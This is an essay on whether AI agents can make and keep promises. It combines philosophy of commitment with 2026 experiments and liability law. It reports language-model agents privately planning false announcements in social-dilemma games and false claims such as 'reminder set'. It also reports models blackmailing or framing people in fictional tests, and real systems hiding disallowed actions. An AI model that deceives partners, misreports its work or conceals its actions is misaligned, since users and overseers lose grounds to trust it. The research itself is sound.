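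Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't have the kind of commitments that moral responsibility requires, however well we can predict what they do. The first of Keshet's two conditions is intrinsic intentionality, which means that a system's states are about something for the system itself. When someone thinks there is a dog in the yard, the thought means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. The second condition is self-attributed action, which means that an agent must be able to take its actions as its own and answer for them. A person who intends to keep a promise can later recognise that she has kept or broken it, and can accept or disown what she did.

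In Keshet's view, language models meet neither condition. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling procedure selects one. If the same prompt produces "I'll finish the accounts" once and "I can't take this on" another time, the difference is random, and nobody has chosen between the two options after weighing them. Keshet adds that a model may produce a statement that people ought to keep their promises and later produce a justification for breaking them, but it cannot reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

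This gives Ana a serious reason to worry about defection. If nothing in the agent treats "I'll do the second half" as its own promise, the sentence is just more text influencing what the agent does next, and a longer or more urgent message could easily outweigh it.

However, the argument from how models work is weaker than it looks. Keshet describes training as learning to predict the next token in human text, with sampling used only afterwards. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, developers also have people or other AI systems rate a model's responses, then adjust the model to produce more of the highly rated ones. This training could make a model treat its earlier promises differently from other text. Whether it does depends on the trained model, and can't be settled by describing how sampling works.

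Goldstein and Levinstein also report evidence that language models represent more than relations between words. Researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a board. They could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. This counts against the idea that such a model's states are about the world only because users interpret them that way. It doesn't show that a model can own a promise, because that requires more than representing the state of a board.

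Meeting both of Keshet's conditions wouldn't make an agent reliable either, since people meet them and still break promises. Hume's farmer Sally can fully understand that she promised to help Frank and still stay at home. Keshet's conclusion is about who can be morally responsible, and it doesn't imply that an agent without intrinsic intentionality must be a fair-weather agent.

### Can a language model make a promise?

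In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen gives a different reason for doubting that the agent's sentence committed it to anything. Promising is a speech act, something a person does by saying something. On an influential account, a speaker performs a speech act only if she intends to affect her listener partly by getting the listener to recognise that intention. She therefore needs a theory of mind, an understanding of how beliefs, desires and intentions lead people to act.

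Tiehen argues that language models lack this because they don't understand causes. He relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who holds that no system can learn what causes what from statistical associations unless it starts with some causal assumptions. In church records from Murcia in Spain, rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The researchers who found this association think that droughts led both to prayers and, eventually, to rain. A chatbot trained on these records could write "Please God, make it rain" at suitable moments without understanding that anyone might answer. Tiehen calls it a "prayer parrot". By the same reasoning, a chatbot that writes "I promise" has made no promise, because it doesn't mean anything by the words, even though they have their usual meaning.

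If Tiehen is right, Ana's agent can't form a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense, because it can't express its readiness to commit itself, but it might still do the accounts every time.

Tiehen points out several places where his argument could fail. Some philosophers think a speech act need only express the speaker's state of mind, or follow a convention, and a language model might do that. He also grants that some researchers are more optimistic about models' ability to reason about causes. Coding agents give some support to that optimism, because they intervene by changing a program, running it and seeing what happens, whereas Pearl's argument is about learning from associations alone.

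The other difficulty is that language models do well on tests of theory of mind. In one study that Tiehen cites, GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about thoughts nested six layers deep, compared with 82% for people. Tiehen replies that people have to infer invisible mental states, whereas a model can learn how words such as "believes" and "wants" occur together in text. He argues that a model that really understood minds would use this understanding all the time, by lying, pleading or threatening to achieve its goals. He says regular lying or blackmail for this purpose would be far more compelling evidence of understanding than any test score. He found little evidence of such behaviour, and his main examples date from 2023.

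Although Tiehen's argument is about inner mechanisms, he accepts behaviour as evidence for or against it. But the behaviour that would convince him isn't reassuring, because an agent that understood Ana's mind well enough to make her a promise would also understand it well enough to deceive her.

### Programmed to keep its word

Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, discuss an objection that seems to rule out committed machines. Commitment involves resisting tempting alternatives, but a robot can hardly resist the option its designers programmed it to value most. If that option is keeping its commitments, the robot seems to keep them because of its programming and not because it is committed.

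The objection assumes that a robot's programming and its promise are competing explanations of what it does. But when a woman raised to keep her word stays late to finish a job because she promised to, her promise still explains why she stayed, and her upbringing explains why the promise mattered to her. A robot's programming and its promise could both explain its behaviour in the same way. Ana's comparison between tasks with and without a promise would show whether promising changes what the agent does, however it came to behave that way.

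Michael and Salice take no position on whether robots can really commit themselves, and study instead the sense of commitment, which people can have even towards machines. For example, someone may be angry with his phone, as if it had betrayed him, when the battery dies and he can't look up the address of a party. Designers can aim for robots that people treat as committed and that respond to people's expectations. A museum robot called Rackham made explicit agreements to guide visitors round an exhibition, checked that they were following, waited for them and adjusted its speed to theirs.

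This approach is useful for designing robots, but Ana could still be let down. Michael and Salice suggest that eye contact, expressive movements and a good reputation could make people more willing to rely on a robot. Some of these cues would make people just as willing to rely on a fair-weather agent. The cues make an agent more reliable only if whatever produces them also affects how it behaves when it is tempted.

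### Temptations nobody has tried

The stricter interpretationist and the realist can now agree about most of the cases Ana has observed, but they may still disagree about what she can conclude from them. Her three tests involved particular temptations, and she wants to know what the agent will do when it stands to gain far more.

The 97% figure is based on the assumption that there are only two types of agent. Suppose there is a third type, which keeps its word 98% of the time under small temptations but only 30% of the time under large ones. Ana starts by treating all three types as equally likely, and her three tests used small temptations. The results almost rule out the fair-weather agent, but they can't distinguish the steady agent from the third type, so each now has a probability of about 49%. The probability that her agent will keep its word under a large temptation is about 64%.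 If she had ignored the third type, she would have put it at 96%.

Fleig-Goldstein describes a system that recycles only to convince people of its virtue, so that it can mislead them later. On this account, the system really is committed to recycling, as part of that plan. Ana might call that a commitment too, but it would last only as long as it served the plan. An agent could similarly keep hundreds of small promises so that people would trust it with a large one.

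Inner structure matters most here. Suppose engineers can examine the agent and tell whether its promise-keeping depends on how much it stands to gain, and that they are right four times out of five. If they report that it doesn't, the probability that the agent will keep its word under a large temptation rises from 64% to 84%. Seeing it keep one promise under a large temptation would raise the probability to 82%. Examining the agent therefore helps Ana in the same way as another test would. It is most valuable when the test would be too dangerous or expensive to run, or when the agent might recognise it as a test.

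Goldstein and Levinstein note that researchers have complete access to the inner workings of language models, but not to those of people. Interpreting what they find is harder. Fleig-Goldstein cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann showing that methods for detecting a model's beliefs could fail on something as simple as a negated sentence. It may therefore be optimistic to assume that an inspection for something as complicated as a commitment would be right four times out of five.

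To predict how the agent will behave under a large temptation, Ana needs to know whether it weighs a promise against possible gains or stops considering the gains once it has promised. Even if she could inspect the agent perfectly, she wouldn't need to find what Keshet requires, because a system might stop considering the gains without its states meaning anything to it. A person whose promises mean a great deal to her might still break one if the gain were large enough. Realists are right that a good record can mislead, and that knowing why an agent keeps its word makes the record more informative, but they haven't shown that the reason has to involve intrinsic intentionality.

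### Being bound, whatever the agent is like

In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, the computer scientist Singh treats a commitment as a public relation between a debtor, who is committed to doing something, and a creditor, to whom the debtor is committed. It is not a pattern of behaviour or a state of mind. If Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, she is committed to the offer even if she made it only to stop Alessia buying from someone else, and even if Alessia doubts that Bianca will deliver. Alessia can complain if the camera doesn't arrive.

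Singh uses overbooking to distinguish commitments from goals. An airline sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. It is committed to every passenger, but it can't have the goal of getting all of them on board. If too many turn up, it pays compensation, and overbooking is still profitable on average. Most passengers get their seats, and anyone left without one has a claim against the airline, whatever its managers intended.

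One practical reason for this approach, as Singh points out in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, is that nobody has a uniform way to determine the beliefs and intentions of agents built by different people. The parties can, however, agree on what each message means. In a purchasing system, an "offer" commits the sender to supplying the goods if the receiver accepts the terms. An agent complies if it never ends an exchange with such a commitment due and unmet. In *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, whether a commitment has been met likewise depends on what happens in the world, and organisations are among the agents that can have commitments.

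On this view, the steady agent and the fair-weather agent are equally committed once each has sent Ana the same message under the same rules. Singh treats compliance as a separate matter, though he accepts that a commitment is more likely to be effective if the committed agent also has the corresponding goal. So Ana can infer very little about what an agent will do from the fact that it is bound in Singh's sense. The commitment does define what counts as a breach, and it allows a marketplace such as eBay to penalise a seller who doesn't deliver. A penalty might make even a fair-weather agent keep its word, provided the penalty affects what the agent is trying to achieve.

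Tiehen's doubts about what a language model can mean don't rule out commitments of this kind, because the shared rules determine what the model's messages do. Keshet's doubts are still relevant to whether anyone can blame the agent itself, and Keshet holds that responsibility stays with the people and organisations behind it.

Whether an agent is bound by a promise also matters to Ana for reasons other than prediction. Suppose two agents each do half the accounts every month with 98% reliability, but only one has promised to. If that agent fails, she can demand the missing work or compensation under the rules that made its message a promise. The other agent, like the neighbour who salts the steps out of habit, owes her nothing if it stops.

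## Do AI agents keep the commitments they announce?

Ana's steady and fair-weather agents were invented. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested whether real language models stick to announced actions, usually in games where a model could earn more by doing something else. The models often did something else, although in the first of these experiments they had not made the announcements themselves.

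### Announcements the models did not make

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Economists use "cheap talk" to mean announcements that people can make freely and break without penalty. The models played six games for three to five players. In each scenario, one model received a prompt containing the rules, what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then chose its action in private. The researchers gave each model every distinct combination of announcements five times and used the most common answer as the result.

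The agent's action differed from its announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. Qwen3-30B had the lowest rate, at 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash the highest, at 68.2%.

But the researchers had assigned the announcements, so that every model would face the same choices. They argue that a model that departs from an assigned announcement would probably also depart from one it chose itself, but that doesn't follow. If a stranger hands Ben a note saying that Ben has promised to carry a table, he may ignore it and still be someone who keeps his word. The prompt also told the models to maximise their payout.

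A useful baseline for the 56.6% is a model that gives its assigned announcement no weight. Such a model would depart from the announcement half the time in the three games with two actions and five times out of six in the three games with six actions, for an average of 66.7%. GPT-5-mini's rate was also 66.7%, and seven of the other eight models had rates between 54% and 68%. The experiment therefore mainly shows that a line in a prompt about a past announcement has little influence on most of these models.

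Some departures from an announcement help everyone. In one game, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish between them, leaving all three with nothing. Suppose the prompt says that the model has announced a catch of two and the others have announced four each. Those catches total ten, so the lake will collapse if everyone does as announced. A model that catches one instead saves the lake, and Shi and colleagues count this as a lie, though a "win-win" one. Models took such departures, which benefited them without harming the group, 72.9% of the time on average when they were available, compared with 38.4% when the model could gain only at the group's expense.

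The researchers also had GPT-5.1 rate the explanations that models gave for 20,428 departures. About half did not mention the announcement, and another 4% mentioned it without acknowledging any change. Another 30% described the change neutrally, for example as reconsidering. Only 16% openly mentioned breaking a promise or reasoned strategically about the announcements. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of these models pursue payoffs unreflectively rather than trying to deceive. But the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", so models may have left out the announcement to save space. The records also contain some noise. In one published example, Qwen3-30B explains why it should stick to its announced catch of zero, but its recorded catch is 5.

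An interpretationist would say that a model like GPT-5-mini is not committed to these announcements, because we can predict its choices by assuming that it picks the option with the highest payoff, but not by assuming that it does what it announced. A realist would say that the experiment is barely relevant to commitment, because a model cannot make a promise its own if someone else wrote it.

### Announcements of their own

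Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, removed this difficulty by letting agents write their own announcements. Five agents played each game for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others in turn, and chose its real action in private after reading all the announcements. It then saw what everyone had done and rated how far it trusted each of them. The researchers used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, and ran each set-up 20 times. When all five agents ran on the same model, they broke the following shares of their announcements:

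| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's Dilemma** | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| **Public Goods** | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| **Tragedy of the Commons** | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| **El Farol Bar** | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| **Volunteer's Dilemma** | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| **Weakest Link** | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

The Tragedy of the Commons is the fishing game. In El Farol Bar, players benefit from going out only if fewer than half of them go, and in the Volunteer's Dilemma everyone suffers unless somebody volunteers.

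No model was consistently honest or dishonest across all the games. Llama broke about one in ten of its announcements in the fishing game and nearly all in the game about whether to go to the bar. Watching an agent play only one of these games would therefore have given little indication of how reliably it would keep its announcements in another.

Claude's perfect record in Weakest Link is less impressive than it looks. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own. If the others choose 5, a player earns 5 by matching them and only 4 by choosing 4, so a player who announced 5 gains nothing by choosing less. This makes the game much like the hundred rounds in which nothing tempted Ana's agent.

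In the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, by contrast, defecting earns more in any single round whatever the others do. In the first round, before the agents had seen how anyone behaved, all three models broke between 89% and 100% of their announcements. People in the trust games described earlier kept about three-quarters of their promises to the partner who had received them. But those people, unlike the agents, had not been instructed to maximise their earnings.

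In most breaches, the agent's private plan had already named a different action from the one it then announced. This was true of about 79% of breaches over all 18 combinations of model and game, and of almost every breach by GPT agents in the Diner's Dilemma. The main exception was GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where the figure was only 4.5% and agents mostly changed their plans after hearing the others.

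The procedure may have encouraged such plans, because each agent was asked separately what it would do and what it would say, and was then reminded of its private plan as it wrote the announcement. Shi and colleagues also warn that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the choice.

Even so, the plans were useful for prediction. Averaged over the 18 combinations, an agent's final action matched its private plan about 86% of the time, but matched its public announcement, which is all Ana would see, only 51% of the time. An interpretationist therefore has good reason to say that these agents have intentions, but little reason to say that they are committed to what they announce.

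The plans also matter for Tiehen's realist argument that language models can't make promises. Tiehen held that regular lying in pursuit of a goal would be much better evidence than any test score that a model understands other minds. These agents planned false announcements round after round. If that behaviour reflects an understanding of other minds and not just the wording of the prompts, it weakens the argument.

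### Cooperating without keeping one's word

The Diner's Dilemma shows why the rate of broken announcements is a poor measure of cooperation. It is a prisoner's dilemma in which five diners split a bill equally. The cheap dish is worth 5 to whoever eats it and costs 2, and the expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. A diner who switches to the expensive dish enjoys 5 more and pays only a fifth of the extra 6, so she gains 3.8 whatever the others order. But if everyone orders the expensive dish, each diner nets 2, instead of the 3 each would get if everyone ordered the cheap one.

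| | Announcements broken | Usual order | Average payoff | Average trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama** | 98.4% | Cheap | 2.99 | 1.07 |
| **GPT** | 96.7% | Expensive | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| **Claude** | 26.7% | Expensive | 2.00 | 2.58 |

GPT agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, which is the deception one would expect. Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, passing up 3.8 points each time, and earned almost as much as full cooperation allows. It is unclear why they announced a less cooperative choice than they meant to make. They hardly trusted each other, although their table would have been the best one for a diner who cared only about her share of the bill.

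Claude agents mostly told the truth after the first round, but they usually announced that they would order the expensive dish. In the Public Goods game, both GPT and Claude agents became honest, but only Claude's groups became noticeably more cooperative. Each player has five tokens and can put any number into a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally, so players earn on average 5 points plus half of what they contribute. By the last round, GPT agents were breaking only 5% of their announcements and Claude agents 8%. The GPT agents earned 5.03 points each, which means they were contributing about 0.06 tokens, while the Claude agents earned 6.07 and were contributing about 2.1.

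Shi and colleagues report that in some groups that mixed Claude and GPT agents, honesty rose while cooperation did not change. In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, about 90% of these agents' announcements were false. By the fourth round, both models were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. Average trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, but payoffs stayed at 2.00 throughout. This did not happen in every mixed group. GPT agents grouped with a single Claude agent still broke 66% of their announcements over the ten rounds.

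*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes another apparently honest defector. Seyedin and colleagues had six models play a public goods game in groups of five and added institutions such as public messages, managers and elections one at a time. When Grok 3 played with copies of itself and couldn't communicate, it contributed something in only 16% of its turns. Its deception rate was just 0.9%, and the paper concludes that it "defects honestly".

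However, the two figures seem to come from different conditions. Grok mostly defected in games where it could not send messages, so it could not have lied. When it could send public messages, it contributed about 95% of the time. Grok is therefore weaker evidence for honest defection than the Claude and GPT diners, who announced that they would defect and then did.

Keeping one's word is thus different from cooperating, and a partner may need both. Suppose Ana's agent says it won't do the second half of the accounts, then does it anyway. It has cooperated, but Ana has probably spent the evening doing that half too. An agent that truthfully says it won't help at least lets her plan, though she has to do the work herself.

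### When models read announcements differently

Cooperating can lower an agent's score in a group that mixes models. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 points, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and didn't close. It was wider when the Llama agent announced last, after hearing everyone else.

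Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats other agents' announcements as binding, so it orders the cheap dish when the others say they will, whereas GPT and Claude treat announcements as non-binding. This explanation fits the tables with GPT, where GPT agents broke 79% of their announcements, but it fits the tables with Claude less well, because Claude agents broke only 14% of theirs.

At any table, a diner who orders the cheap dish ends up 5 points behind one who orders the expensive dish, and each cheap order adds 1 point to the table's total. The average payoffs of 0.02 and 2.62 therefore imply that the Llama agent ordered the cheap dish in about 52% of rounds and the Claude agents almost never did. So the Claude agents had usually said they would order the expensive dish, and the Llama agent often ordered the cheap one anyway. This looks more like unreciprocated cooperation than misplaced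 trust.

The pattern also reversed when two Llama agents were grouped with three GPT agents, with the Llama agents earning an average of 2.85 points more than the GPT agents. The idea that each model has its own consistent way of interpreting announcements is therefore still a hypothesis.

If it is right, two agents could tell each other "I'll order the cheap dish" without having an agreement. On Gilbert's account, they would need to express to each other that they are ready to be bound, and an agent that does not intend its words to bind it has not clearly done so. Interpretationists would reach a similar conclusion because no single attribution would predict what both agents do. Shared rules like those Singh proposes would settle what the words mean, but the agents could still break the rules.

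### Talk, punishment and private deals

AI agents sometimes cooperate more when they can announce their intentions. Seyedin and colleagues found that agents contributed something in 59% of turns on average when they couldn't communicate, and in 92% when they could send public messages. Private messages alone raised the average only to 70%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed less often with private messages than with no communication. Public messages may have helped by letting agents see that others meant to contribute, so the increase doesn't show that agents felt bound by what they had said.

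Qwen Plus shows that an agent can cooperate more without reliably keeping its word. It contributed nothing when it couldn't communicate and had no manager. Under a manager who could fine free riders, it contributed in 56% to 76% of turns, depending on how the group chose the manager, but between 13% and 33% of its stated intentions were still false. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok were never caught deceiving when everyone could see whom the manager had punished and why. When the manager punished anonymously, their deception rates rose to between 2.0% and 4.3%.

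Those last differences are small, and the experiment was noisy. Each set-up ran only five times. Without communication or a manager, Gemini contributed in 96% of turns in one experiment and 55.5% in another. A language model also sorted the vaguer messages, and the researchers had not checked its categories of private message against human judgment.

Seyedin and colleagues found that some agents privately offered each other rewards in exchange for votes in the election of a manager, so each side had something to deliver. Of the deals they could trace to the end, both sides fulfilled only 18%, while the voter broke 39% and the manager broke 33%. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues had found that people kept promises to their partner more often when the partner had promised something too. Agents might behave differently, but Seyedin and colleagues did not compare these deals with one-sided promises,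 so the low figure can't show whether exchanging promises made agents more likely to keep them.

### Promises that nothing could fulfil

All the agents in these games could have done what they announced. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, study promises that fail because nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry them out, which they call empty commitments. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot to remind her about the accounts at five, and it answers "Sure, I'll remind you". If the chatbot runs only when she writes to it, no reminder will come, even without any temptation to break the promise.

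An agent's promise can be empty because the agent lacks the means to keep it, such as a way to send email. The agent may also not be running at the promised time, or it may promise that a colleague will call when it has no way to ask one. Tang and colleagues distinguish these empty promises from false claims, such as "Reminder set" when the agent has set nothing, and from promises the agent makes without using the tool that would let it keep them.

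Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, received 293 requests for later action. When they had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9% of their replies made an empty commitment or, less often, a false claim. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in these ways in 4.4% of replies and usually explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted.

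An automatic checker produced these figures, and it sometimes misclassified honest replies as empty promises. Even if every such disagreement with human readers counted in the models' favour, the four open models would still have failed at least 31.5% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol also served as the judge, so its own low rate deserves some caution.

The researchers then tried three remedies: telling the models in plain sentences when they would run and what they could remember, explicitly instructing them to use a tool or decline, and having the checker flag bad replies for the model to rewrite. The table shows how each remedy changed the results for the four open models, in percentage points.

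| | Failures, no tools | Failures, scheduler available | Needless refusals, scheduler available |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Facts about the software** | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| **Instructions** | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| **Checking and rewriting** | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

On Fleig-Goldstein's account, a committed system changes its strategy when its constraints change. These models only partly did so. When they had a scheduler, they used it in 54.8% of replies, and the failure rate fell to 14.8%. But they still made some promises without scheduling anything, and telling them the facts didn't help with that.

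An interpretationist who credits the chatbot with a commitment to remind Ana will predict a reminder that never arrives. Someone who knows the chatbot has no scheduler will correctly predict no reminder, without considering its mind. Realists can add that a speaker who took a promise as her own would check whether she could keep it. GPT-6.1 Sol's replies look more like those of such a speaker, although training a model to decline impossible requests could produce the same replies. In either case, Ana can learn more from a list of the agent's tools than from how sincerely it writes.

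### Do reasons carry further than trained behaviour?

Developers could also train agents to behave better when tempted. A realist might expect an agent that has learned only the right behaviour to defect in situations unlike its training, and might expect better from an agent that has learned the reasons for that behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

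Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did something like this in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses to such scenarios, in which the assistant was also more likely to discuss its ethics and values. Training on the best set of these responses reduced the rate to about 3%. The assistant resisted in both this set and the original transcripts, so training on resistance alone can't explain the difference.

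In a further set of transcripts, the assistant faced no temptation itself but advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on these transcripts worked as well as training on scenarios like those in the test, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

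Training on scenarios similar to the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour in those scenarios but not in separate automated audits, where the model that had learned from giving advice did better. An agent with the narrower training is particularly dangerous to someone like Ana because it would pass any test that resembled its training but might still fail in a new situation.

Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether Claude kept promises, so their results bear on commitment only by analogy. They use "reasoning" to mean the explanation the model writes for the user, which may differ from whatever produces its behaviour. The answers that gave reasons may also have been better in other ways. The researchers warn that a model trained on documents about the constitution could learn to recite it without internalising it.

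Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems, between its initial training and its later training on tasks. The two kinds of document led to similar scores in realistic tests of conversation and agent work. But Kutasov and colleagues cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by combining documents about the constitution with stories about admirable AI systems. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, so either result may be specific to its setting.

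Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents are a reason not to assume that good results in fictional scenarios will carry over to real use, though they don't show that the advice training failed. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so private plans like those in the game experiments may reveal less about newer agents.

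For interpretationists, which commitments an agent has depends on how far its training carries over to new situations. If it keeps its word only in situations like those it trained on, "it keeps its word" is the wrong description, and a narrower one predicts its behaviour better. Examples with reasons worked better than examples without them, which gives realists some encouragement. But Kutasov and colleagues measured success by the model's behaviour, which could improve after the model read reasons even if it adopted none of them as its own.

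For a direct test, researchers could train one copy of a model on examples of agents keeping costly promises, and another copy on the same examples with the reasons for keeping them. They could then put both in an unfamiliar game, ask for a promise in half the rounds and raise the gain from defecting until each copy defected. If the copy trained with the reasons kept cooperating at larger gains than the other copy, but only in the rounds where it had promised, it would have learned something about promising and not just a general habit of cooperating.

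## Who answers for an AI agent's broken commitment?

At six o'clock Ana's accounts are unfinished because the agent took the other user's job. If Ben had let her down, she could have rung him and demanded an explanation. She can complain to the agent too, and it will probably produce a fluent apology, but it isn't clear that anyone will have answered to her for the broken commitment.

### A reason to perform, and someone to pay

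Answerability could help Ana in two ways. Someone who expects a justified demand to explain a failure has a reason to do the work. And if Ana knows who owes her the work, she can have it finished or claim compensation, even if whoever owes it doesn't care about having failed.

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, expect a rational software agent to put more resources into goals it is accountable for, to avoid sanctions. They borrow a three-stage process from research on public administration. The agent first gives an account of what it did. The person entitled to the account then questions it and decides on a remedy, such as redoing the work, paying compensation or changing a procedure. The questioning lets an agent show that it failed for reasons outside its control.

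In one fictional example, a robot delivers earthquake supplies hours late. It explains that it gave way to a rescue robot and then met an obstacle missing from its map. A rule allowed it to request a new survey only if its map was at least a day old, so the human operator lowers that minimum to an hour. This fix requires an accurate record and someone with the authority to change the rule, but it doesn't require the robot to feel guilt.

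Among people, blame also helps to train responsible agents, as Vallor and Vierkant argue in *Find the Gap*. They compare being responsible to being good at mountain biking, since people have to keep up both skills, and other people's reactions help them stay responsible. This depends on each party being vulnerable to the other. An AI system has no such vulnerability, so they think we should direct blame at the humans who design and use it. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) make a related claim in *AI assertion*, that only a speaker that listeners can sanction can make assertions, and they argue that current language models don't meet this condition.

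A developer could still lower an agent's training score whenever a user complained, and this might make the agent more punctual. But the penalty would have the same effect whether or not the complaint was justified. A partner who is moved by blame should respond differently to someone she has let down than to someone who is merely annoyed.

An agent that can't deserve punishment might still be able to explain itself. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* notes that by "responsibility" writers sometimes mean deserving punishment and sometimes having to explain and justify one's conduct. Vallor and Vierkant point out, though, that language models often make up explanations when challenged about their mistakes. People do this too, but Ana should still trust a log of what the agent did over the agent's own explanation.

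The remedy requires only a record and an owner who can pay. Suppose late accounts cost Ana $200 and the agent misses one deadline in ten, so she loses an average of $20 per job. If the owner compensates her in full for nine out of ten failures, her average loss falls to $2, although the agent is no more punctual. The owner pays an average of $18 per job, so it would gain from any fix that ended the failures for less than $18 per job. Holding the owner answerable can therefore make the agent more reliable, even if the agent is indifferent to blame.

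### Promises that nobody seems to owe

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a learning machine does something that someone should answer for, but no human could have predicted or controlled it. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that chatbots create a new kind, which he calls a speech act responsibility gap. When a chatbot writes "I promise" and doesn't deliver, the user has a personal complaint, as someone who was owed something, but nobody to address it to. Löhr doesn't think we can dismiss this gap as an accident, because it is hard to make sense of a promise unless somebody owes something.

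Several philosophers reply that the chatbot is only a proxy through which its owner makes the promise. Löhr accepts this for simple assistants. If you order chocolate through Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you the chocolate, just as if you had ordered it on Amazon's website.

But Löhr imagines a later Alexa that takes a year to adapt to its user, and whose manual warns that it will make mistakes in the meantime. You tell it to turn on the oven at six and come home to cold food. Or Alexa promises to buy a new product as soon as it comes out, but doesn't. Amazon's technicians find no defect, and they can't discover why the system failed or make it learn what you need. Amazon would have to answer for a defective product, but this one works as advertised. Löhr concludes that what the company owes can differ from what the chatbot apparently promised, and that no human or company owes the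 difference.

He therefore thinks we must either broaden our notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots or conclude that chatbots don't really speak, which would leave us with no language for describing what they do. He finds the first option more attractive.

Löhr concludes that the company isn't responsible, partly because it lacks control. That reasoning is plausible for blame but not for debts. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes the bank the money if the friend defaults, even if she couldn't have prevented it. Amazon could guarantee its assistant's promises in the same way, and Löhr allows that a new law can fill a responsibility gap. Amazon would also owe the guarantee to the particular user who received the promise, which is the personal relation he thinks the proxy view misses.

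A guarantor can pay for a ruined dinner but may not be able to explain why the oven stayed off, so that part of the gap would remain. The broader notion of responsibility that Löhr prefers wouldn't close it either. Calling the chatbot responsible doesn't make its explanations true or give it money to pay Ana.

### Will the owner pay?

Some courts already hold companies responsible for what their AI systems say. *When your agent promises something that is not true* (Vonk, 2026) describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a man that he could claim a discount after booking a flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this. In June 2026 a Munich court treated false claims in Google's AI-written search summaries as Google's own statements, according to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026).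 Both cases concerned false statements rather than an agent's failure to keep a promise it could have kept.

Owners don't always honour their chatbots' offers voluntarily. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, reports that a car dealer withdrew its chatbot's offer because it was too good. Sources also disagree about whether owners should have to honour such offers. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an agent's owner ultimate responsibility for it. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) holds that users accept the risk of a broken promise when they choose to rely on an agent. That risk is a good reason for Ana to have a backup plan, but if the law took this view, the company would lose its $18 incentive to fix the agent.

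Sometimes there is no owner to pursue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an owner may die while the agent keeps running, or hide behind anonymous shell companies. It therefore recommends developing ways to hold the AI itself accountable. For Ana's purposes, a deposit that the agent forfeits when it breaks a promise would be enough, even if the agent didn't mind losing it.

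Even when the AI's owner is in court, the injured person may end up with some of the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each two cases of accidental harm involving AI. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI system. Then they learned that the AI could not legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

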